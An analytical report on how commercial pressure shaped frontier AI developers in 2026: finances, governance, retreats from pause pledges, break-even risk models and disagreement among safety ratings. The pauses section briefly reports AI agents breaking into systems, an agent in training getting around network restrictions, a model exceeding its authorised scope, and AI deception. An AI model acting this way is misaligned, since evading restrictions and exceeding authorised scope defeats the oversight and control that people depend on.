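Newer work complicates the finding about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The two results probably differ because the teams in the 2013 model race once and have no agreement to monitor, whereas two firms slowing down together each need to know that the other hasn't sped up. Hidden capabilities are a practical problem for any agreement between companies, since Anthropic had three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

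Some experimental evidence supports the general mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. Those who were behind chose it more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. The researchers concluded that attitudes to risk alone could not explain the choices. The participants didn't face regulators, lawsuits or their own safety staff, so the effect may differ in size at companies.

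### How the companies get their money

Companies can face the same competition with very different finances. Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index illustrate the range.

| Company | Main sources of money | Share listing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sales of Claude and outside investors | Listed in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Sales of ChatGPT and other products, and outside investors | Planned for the first half of 2027 |
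| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising and other products | Parent listed |
| Meta | Advertising | Listed |
| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX, which also sells computing power to Anthropic | Parent listed in June 2026 |

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The much larger net losses in press reports come mainly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

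Anthropic's future bills are the greater source of pressure. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. That first year's bill is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. However, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing and a related private sale of shares raised roughly another $105 billion. Together, these could cover the first year's bill about three times over, but paying later bills depends on growth. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that most of its revenue rises and falls with usage while many of its costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of default.

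Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to keep releasing models. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that models released in the previous six months generated more than 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue. At the reported total, that is at least $13.6 billion. Many customers have no long-term contract and can leave if a rival's model is better. A six-month delay in releasing models would put a large part of that revenue at risk, although some customers would keep using older models.

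OpenAI seems to be under more financial strain, although much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said publicly that it ended the third quarter with close to $50 billion in annualised revenue, a projection of yearly sales from current subscriptions and usage. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026)). They blamed a weak response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

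Also citing unnamed sources, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including shares paid to staff. 聯合新聞網's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, which relays the report, adds that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering its target from $30 billion. If these figures are right, OpenAI's quarterly operating loss was about 24 times Anthropic's. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to cover losses at that rate for over two years. But it has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

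Google DeepMind and Meta can pay for AI research with advertising money. Anthropic has no such business, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* points out. Still, a profitable parent doesn't remove the need for capital. In autumn 2026, Meta was seeking to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, its largest such fundraising, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). A parent can also demand that its AI division protect the main business, which for Google means keeping people from moving their searches to a rival's chatbot.

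### Who can overrule management

A company's legal form influences how much commercial pressure affects its decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This requirement allows the directors to give up profit for safety, but does not specify how much.

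Anthropic's public shareholders have little power to object. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that any four founders can decide how the founders' votes are cast on ordinary issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares, elects four of the seven directors.

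The trust is a weaker check on the founders than on investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good general governance body rather than one focused on AI safety. Employees may care more about safety than outside investors do, but they own shares too, and a long delay could cost them a lot of money.

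At the other companies, the gap is mostly inside management. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. The institute also found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Elon Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes, a model that Anthropic partly borrowed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

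Founders who control their company can resist shareholders, whether those shareholders want it to move faster or to be more careful. Customers, lenders and suppliers can still put pressure on the company without holding any votes. Grandhi notes that Amazon is Anthropic's investor, lender, cloud provider, reseller, customer and competitor.

### Promises that companies weakened

The clearest evidence of developers yielding to commercial pressure is the retreat from promises to pause. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training or releasing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer stopped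 alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

In July, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers wrote that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse its retreat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Those concerns could have affected how harshly they judged the changes, but anyone can compare the old and new wording of Anthropic's policy.

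Competition for the lead explains the pattern of weakened pledges better than shortage of money does, since it affects rich and poor companies alike and appears in Anthropic's own reasoning. Anthropic rewrote its policy in a quarter when its revenue was $4.73 billion, and its revenue reached about $11.6 billion in the next quarter. Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges despite their advertising income. Some companies may also have decided that their old thresholds were badly designed, or wanted to avoid precise promises that could be enforced under a law such as California's.

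### Pauses and withheld releases

Companies also slowed down several times in 2026, at some cost to themselves.

| Company | When | What it held back | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | General release of Mythos Preview | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| OpenAI | August | Training aimed at upcoming products, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, until 28 August | To strengthen controls after the Hugging Face attack |
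| Anthropic | August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | To improve security after its agents' break-ins |
| Meta | By September | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI | September | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training got around network restrictions |
| OpenAI | September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

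The August details come from OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* and an Anthropic post of 31 August. Zuckerberg disclosed Meta's delay himself. The Press Trust of India covered OpenAI's report on its September pause, and Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report on the shelved release.

Earlier estimates suggest that rivals needed between 47 and 84 days to match three of OpenAI's leading models. A two-week pause that stopped all of OpenAI's progress would have used up roughly a sixth to a third of such a lead. The August pause probably used up less, because it covered only some of OpenAI's training. It was still a real sacrifice for a company trying to catch up with Anthropic in sales.

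Most of these delays followed a visible failure. After its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI faced possible lawsuits, investigations and new rules, so stopping may have been the best commercial choice as well as the safest. The delays are good evidence that companies will stop briefly when their own systems have just misbehaved, but weaker evidence that a company would stop for months because of a danger that had not yet appeared, as the old pledges promised. They also did not keep OpenAI from the market for long, since it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by November, about two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

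OpenAI's postponed share listing is harder to interpret. In September, OpenAI said that after several cyberattacks and cases of deception by AI systems, it was not the "most prudent" time to list, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026). By December, there were also reports of weak demand for its shares, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) says OpenAI cut its fundraising targets because investor interest fell short of expectations. Safety may have been a reason for the delay in September, but OpenAI would also have had reason to wait if it expected a poor price.

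Anthropic has turned down money in other cases. The Future of Life Institute reports that it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In August, Anthropic also cut off customers who had broken its rules. It estimates that they brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This is weaker evidence that Anthropic puts safety first, because Mint expects that these customers included AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers, which Anthropic would also want to stop for commercial reasons.

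### Calls to slow down together

In the race model, teams that would not slow down alone can all gain by slowing down together, and the companies have increasingly asked for this. The Future of Life Institute records that by July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify. None promised to go first or defined what would trigger or end a pause.

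Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an essay on 12 September. According to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to advance alignment. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed the call. Anthropic committed by itself to one step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

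A company that promises to slow down if others do gives up nothing until they do, so the promise is weak evidence of how it would behave under pressure. The promise may still be sincere, since a company that wanted to slow down but feared losing its place to a less careful rival would make the same offer. Access for outside evaluators is better evidence because anyone can check whether they arrived and what they could see. The White House accord that six American companies signed in late September does not resolve whether they would slow down, because it is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors rather than the pace of development.

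Anthropic's own statements that autumn were mixed. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI systems to improve their successors. Anthropic also concedes in the prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But on the day of the listing in November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take whatever time it needs to be confident that its systems are safe and that people can control them. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

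Amodei's promise is stricter than Anthropic's current policy because it has no exception for competitors. The policy drops the duty to delay once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The two would conflict if Anthropic fell behind and could not show that its next model was safe. The policy is the more reliable guide to what Anthropic would do, because it sets out a procedure and specifies who must approve the decision.

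### Why pressure should not get its own score

Because commercial pressure adds to risk only through a company's research, releases and safeguards, a comparison that already measures those has counted its effect.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models that would each carry a 1% yearly risk without safeguards, and both companies' safeguards remove 80% of it, leaving 0.2% each. One company has large debts and the other has a rich parent company, but this doesn't affect the risk from their models today. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the indebted company will weaken its safeguards next year until they remove only 60% of the risk, and a 10% chance that the other will. The expected risk for next year is then 0.26% for the indebted company and 0.22% for the other, so the difference in commercial pressure changes the forecast by 0.04 percentage points. If the indebted company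 does weaken its safeguards, its measured risk rises to 0.4%, and adding a penalty for its debts would count the same harm twice.

Commercial pressure is most useful for predicting conduct that nobody can observe yet. These predictions are rough, since the evidence from 2026 does not show that the companies with the weakest finances behaved worst. OpenAI made the most visible pauses while it was losing far more money than Anthropic, and well-funded companies also weakened their pledges.

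No measure of a company's own safeguards includes payments between rivals. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI, SpaceX's AI business, up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That money could help pay for new versions of Grok, which has done poorly in outside safety tests. But xAI can't train Grok on the chips Anthropic is using, so the deal could raise or lower overall risk.

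OpenAI's finances give more reason to watch its next decisions than any other company's do. It wants to list its shares in the first half of 2027, its sales have reportedly missed their target, and it says it expects to earn more from cybersecurity, among other areas. It is preparing new models for that market, although it already rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity risk. If it loosens access to those models or shortens their testing before the listing, that would be stronger evidence that commercial pressure is affecting its conduct than anything in its accounts.

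## Does a careful developer at the frontier lower the total risk?

Competition puts pressure on careful companies too, so adding one to the race could lower or raise the total risk. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a company run on Anthropic's principles could leave the world facing less danger from AI than if nobody had founded it. In other words, he thinks Anthropic's but-for contribution to the risk is negative. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but it is possible to work out what would have to be true for him to be right, and to check some of it.

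### Anthropic's case for competing at the front

Part of the argument is that if somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, a careful company that gets there first displaces a less careful one. Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet" in a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building the technology could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

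Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) puts more weight on research. Anthropic argues that some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. It adds that API access is not enough, because studying a model's inner workings or retraining it requires developing it in-house. Sam Bowman of Anthropic similarly treats a shortage of computing power or a botched training run as a threat to the company's safety work in *The Checklist*.

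This argument could justify almost any spending on capability, since each stronger model is a better subject for safety research. It is also weaker than it was in 2023, because open-weight models now trail the frontier by months, and outside researchers can examine the internals of fairly strong models and retrain them without building their own. They still can't see how a leading company trained its latest model or repeat the training at that scale.

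Anthropic also expects rivals to copy its responsible practices, a process Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name a practice or a company in this account, so outsiders can't check it.

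Anthropic has acknowledged from early on that its strategy could speed up AI. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By November 2026, a Claude model led a general capability index. Amodei now writes that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic's restraint in 2022 is therefore poor evidence of how it affects the pace of AI today.

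### The case against another strong competitor

A new competitor can raise the total risk even if its own models are the safest. It may push its rivals to move faster, and it may attract money and talent that would otherwise have gone to other fields. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that Anthropic said nothing about the incentives its founders, funders and employees have to accelerate. He also asks why other developers would take notice of the safety research it published.

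By October 2026, critics could point to Anthropic's record. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a list by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that includes a team designing Anthropic's own chips, computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of costly choices made for safety, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biology requests very aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can give up money for safety while still pushing the frontier forward.

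A careful developer's effect on talent is mixed. Amodei says many recruits joined because of a responsible practice. Some would have worked for a rival anyway, but others might never have worked on frontier AI. A company that warns of catastrophe while building the technology may also make the race look respectable, since people may assume that such a worried company would stop if the work weren't reasonably safe. This effect on the race's reputation is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

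In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the LessWrong user CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. In CA23's account, it would then continue and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that would prevent others from causing a catastrophe with AI. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for the research meant to justify the racing. CA23 still concedes that Anthropic's models behave better than OpenAI's in everyday ways, and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

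### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's complaint was that the safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, not that it was fake. Coxon also objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

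Coxon nevertheless told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he didn't think it was currently cutting corners on safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. But he worried about what would come next, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

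His finances make the comparison more credible. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he still owned OpenAI shares, so he had no financial reason to rate Anthropic higher. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He based his prediction that it will cut corners on its incentives, and had not seen it do so.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that two Anthropic researchers publicly supported parts of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Caras y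 Caretas' *Investigador de Anthropic renunció porque la IA "podría matarnos a todos"* reports that Hubinger also called the risk from current models low. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic when Coxon left, though they agree on much of the danger.

Coxon's career fits part of Anthropic's argument, since the company's reputation for safety drew him away from a less careful rival. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying a Wall Street Journal interview, says he left OpenAI for that reason and found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. But his job was to make Anthropic's models more capable. He came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

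### A break-even case

A simple calculation shows how good the careful company has to be. Assume that only the first developer of a dangerous system matters, and that without the new company this developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The careful entrant gets there first 30% of the time and fails 5% of the time. If its rivals' failure rate is r, then:

total risk = 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × r

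If rivals behave as before, r stays at 10% and the total falls to 8.5%. If competition makes them less careful, r rises and the benefit shrinks. The total returns to 10% when r = (10% − 1.5%) ÷ 0.7, or about 12.1%. The entrant therefore lowers the total risk only if its presence raises r by less than about a fifth.

The limit moves a lot with the other inputs:

| Failure rate without the entrant | Entrant gets there first | Entrant's failure rate | Rivals' break-even failure rate | Increase from the original rate |
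|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 12.1% | 21% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 10.6% | 6% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 15.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 13.4% | 34% |
| 10% | 30% | 8% | 10.9% | 9% |
| 60% | 30% | 55% | 62.1% | 4% |

If an entrant seldom wins, it raises the total risk by making its rivals even slightly less careful. This is why an entrant would want to lead, but trying harder to lead also puts more pressure on its rivals. The race may also weaken the entrant's own precautions. If its failure rate rises from 5% to 7%, the rivals' break-even rate drops from 12.1% to 11.3%.

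In the last row, safety is so hard that being careful barely helps. Anthropic considered a similar possibility in its 2023 essay. In the essay's pessimistic scenario, nobody can control very advanced AI, and Anthropic says its role would then be to gather evidence of this and help stop development. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, so a careful entrant has little risk to remove. The case for building is strongest between these two, where a lot of safety work could prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also wrote that it should act as if it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. Critics can fairly ask whether leading the race is consistent with that.

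Nobody has measured how much a careful entrant changes its rivals' failure rate. Even the race model in the previous section gives no single answer. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67% if capability matters little, but doesn't raise it if capability matters three times as much.

### What the calculation leaves out

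The entrant may also make the dangerous system arrive sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare. Suppose an extra year of preparation would cut every developer's failure rate by three percentage points. If rivals are otherwise as careful as before, the entrant's benefit is 1.5 points, which would be cancelled if the system arrived six months sooner. A seven-week acceleration, the rough estimate for a leading company, would add only about 0.4 points of risk, but the increase could be much larger if years of competition with Anthropic have made OpenAI and Google move faster.

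The effect also depends on which company the entrant displaces. Suppose two existing companies are equally likely to win, one with a 6% failure rate and the other with 14%, so the average is again 10%. If the entrant takes its 30% chance of winning entirely from the worse company, the total falls to 7.3%. If it takes it all from the better one, the total falls only to 9.7%. Where the entrant's careful people come from can matter too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021 (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026), and OpenAI may have become less careful without them.

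The biggest omission is the risk from systems built after the first one. If both existing companies will eventually build dangerous systems, each with an independent 10% chance of failure, the total risk is 19%. Adding a third company with a 5% chance of failure raises the total to about 23%, even though it is the safest of the three. To keep the total at 19%, the third company would have to lower both rivals' chances of failure from 10% to about 7.7%.

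Displacement therefore works only if arriving first changes what happens next. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If so, the careful company could lower the risk from later systems. A pivotal act would do this more drastically, but it would require one company to take enormous power. Without either, a careful developer can lower the total risk only by improving its rivals' behaviour, so it matters whether good practice spreads.

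### Do rivals copy good practice?

Safety frameworks are the main test of whether a careful developer lowers the total risk. METR introduced the idea in 2023 and dates the first framework to September of that year, when Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies.

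Anthropic counts OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as successes of its own policy. Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though he strongly criticizes the policy's later changes. The timing supports this claim for OpenAI, which published its framework months before the Seoul promise, but Google DeepMind may have timed its own for the summit. METR had also proposed the idea to the whole industry, so OpenAI might have adopted it without Anthropic's example. The other nine companies published after Seoul, and their promise to governments explains this at least as well as imitation does.

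New laws explain less of the early growth. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the legislature passed it in September 2025, when most of the twelve policies already existed. The law does give companies a reason to keep their frameworks. It may also have helped the practice spread, because legislators could require what several companies already claimed to be doing.

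Some companies adopted the idea of a safety framework without the parts most relevant to a catastrophe. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight. Cohere's framework is mostly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

Weaker commitments may spread too. Anthropic broadened the clause that lets it lower safeguards in response to rivals several months before Google DeepMind and OpenAI published similar conditions, and all three have since retreated from their pledges to pause. If the order of events suggests that rivals copied Anthropic's framework, it similarly suggests that they copied its exceptions, though competition could also have pushed all three the same way. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's broken promises made it harder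 for developers and governments to trust one another enough to coordinate.

Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded outside evaluators is the clearest recent case of one company following another. It is better evidence of influence than two companies publishing similar documents months apart. But OpenAI has only made a promise so far, while Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators.

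### Influence over law

Even CA23 accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Whether that influence raises or lowers risk depends on which laws the company supports. Amodei lists Anthropic's support for SB 53 among its costly choices for safety. A rule that binds every developer could lower their failure rates more than one company's example would.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, is a harder case. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. He reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wanted any override to be narrow and would revise the text. Cimino said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous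 model that lacked sufficient safeguards. Calvin objected that the draft set an enormously high bar for doing so. A safety-minded company can therefore use its influence to support one strong law and also to propose replacing others with something weaker.

### Why the most careful company can still be a disputed contributor

Even a perfect rating of safety practice would measure only the entrant's own failure rate, the 5% in the calculation. The total risk also depends on how often the company is first to build dangerous systems, how its rivals respond and how much sooner those systems arrive. Coxon can therefore call Anthropic by far the more responsible company and still think it should not be racing. Amodei agrees that competition can make the danger worse, and both want developers to slow down together, but they disagree about whether a company should stay at the frontier until that happens.

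Whether Anthropic should have entered the AI race is a different question from whether it should stop now. If it stopped, its chance of winning would pass to its rivals, but the money it attracted and the competition it created would remain. Someone could reasonably think that founding Anthropic raised the risk and that stopping now would raise it further.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz describes the blogger Scott Alexander's argument against pressing careful companies to stop on their own. Alexander prefers a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, much of the remaining hope lies with companies that take alignment seriously, and persuading them to quit would throw that hope away. He thinks stopping alone makes more sense if alignment is very unlikely to succeed during a race. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping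 to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that people who quit and raise the alarm obviously have an effect.

Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views by the next day. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, citing the speed at which AI was improving itself and the attack on Hugging Face. He did not give the resignation as a reason.

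## Why do the rankings disagree?

People who agree that Anthropic is careful can still disagree about whether it lowers the total risk, because that depends on how its rivals respond. Even ratings of safety practice, which leave out those responses, rank developers differently. SaferAI scores Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, for example, while AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead.

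### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six rating agencies gave to the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' scores would be 1 if they rose and fell exactly together, and about 0 if they were unrelated. Across pairs of agencies, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For governance alone, the average was 0.30.

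Credit ratings from different agencies, by comparison, have a correlation of about 0.99. The agencies all estimate roughly the same thing, the chance that a borrower will default. ESG raters have no shared definition of what they are measuring, and neither do people who rate AI companies on safety.

Berg and colleagues separate three sources of disagreement:

- **Scope:** raters include different things. One agency may count a company's lobbying while another ignores it.
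- **Measurement:** raters judge the same thing in different ways. One may assess how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits.
- **Weight:** raters disagree about how much each item matters.

"Aggregate Confusion" sorted 709 indicators from ESG rating agencies into 64 common categories and estimated how each agency combined its category scores. Differences in how the agencies measured the same categories explained 56% of the disagreement between their ratings, differences in which categories they included explained 38%, and differences in weighting explained only 6%. The paper also found a "rater effect", meaning that a company that did well in one of an agency's categories tended to do well in that agency's other categories too. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores.

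Nobody has done the same calculation for AI safety ratings, and there are too few companies for it to work well, but a rough comparison is possible. For the companies each pair of raters has in common, the correlation is 0.76 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, 0.83 between SaferAI and the December 2025 AI Safety Index, and 0.93 between AI Lab Watch and the July 2025 index. These correlations are higher than any of the ESG figures, but each is based on five or six companies. Much of the agreement comes from all three raters putting Anthropic first and xAI near the bottom.

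The rankings can differ widely in scope. IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI 14 in the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only disclosure, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came in the middle. IBM doesn't appear in the ratings by SaferAI, AI Lab Watch or the Future of Life Institute.

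AI Lab Watch rated OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad companies because of their activities. A commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* thought their incentives were much worse than those of an AI division inside a large technology company. Google's AI staff, for instance, hold shares whose value depends less on AI. A rating that included incentives might therefore rate Google DeepMind more favorably.

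### How Meta and Google DeepMind change places

The table includes OpenAI because its distance from Google DeepMind also varies a lot between ratings.

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, late 2025 | 20% | 21% | 33% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 21% | 5% | 17% |
| AI Safety Index, Safety Frameworks domain, December 2025 | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| AI Safety Index, overall, December 2025 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 2.31 |

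SaferAI's researchers attribute the reversal mainly to scope. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they score only written commitments, while the other raters also count things such as safety research and the test results in model cards. (They also cite a slightly different AI Lab Watch score for Google DeepMind, 20%.) Meta's framework commits it more clearly to risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to harm. It describes specific scenarios, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected company network, and makes more detailed commitments on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework covers a wider range of risks but relies more on optional wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

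Stein-Perlman's July 2025 category scores partly support this explanation. Google DeepMind led Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so no change of weights could have put Meta ahead. About 70% of the gap came from risk assessment and support for safety research, and Google DeepMind led by 28 percentage points in each. Safety research is outside SaferAI's scope. For risk assessment, the rankings differ more in how they measure it, because SaferAI looks at what a company promises to test and Stein-Perlman looks at what it has tested.

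Scope does little to explain why SaferAI's ratings disagree with the AI Safety Index's Safety Frameworks domain, which also rates published frameworks and uses indicators taken from SaferAI. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind the same C+ as Anthropic and OpenAI, a full letter grade above Meta. At about the same time, SaferAI put Google DeepMind 13 points behind OpenAI and one point behind Meta. The panel and SaferAI judged much the same text differently, unless they read different versions of the frameworks.

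The panel's comments from July 2026 may partly explain the disagreement. Reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling", as SaferAI had, but marked it down for weak coverage of chemical and biological risks, undisclosed thresholds and a board with no power over deployment. They credited Google DeepMind for basing its security levels on work by RAND, a research organisation, but criticised its unclear decision-making. SaferAI and the panel therefore agreed about Meta's main strength but weighted its weaknesses differently.

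Google DeepMind may also have scored higher because raters knew it does a lot of safety research and so read its vague promises more generously. This affected SaferAI's scorers less because they assessed only the frameworks, although they presumably knew the companies' reputations too.

Neither SaferAI's order nor the size of the panel's gap is very stable. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 27% for treating risks and Meta 20%, while Meta led in the other three groups of criteria. If treating risks counted for 35% of the total instead of 25%, with the other groups sharing the rest equally, Google DeepMind would lead. Raising Google DeepMind's scores from 25% to 50% on about three criteria of average weight would also close the one-point gap. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave both companies' frameworks a D+ in July 2025, put them a full grade apart in December, and gave them a C and a C-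 in July 2026. Both companies revised their frameworks during that time, which may explain some of the changes.

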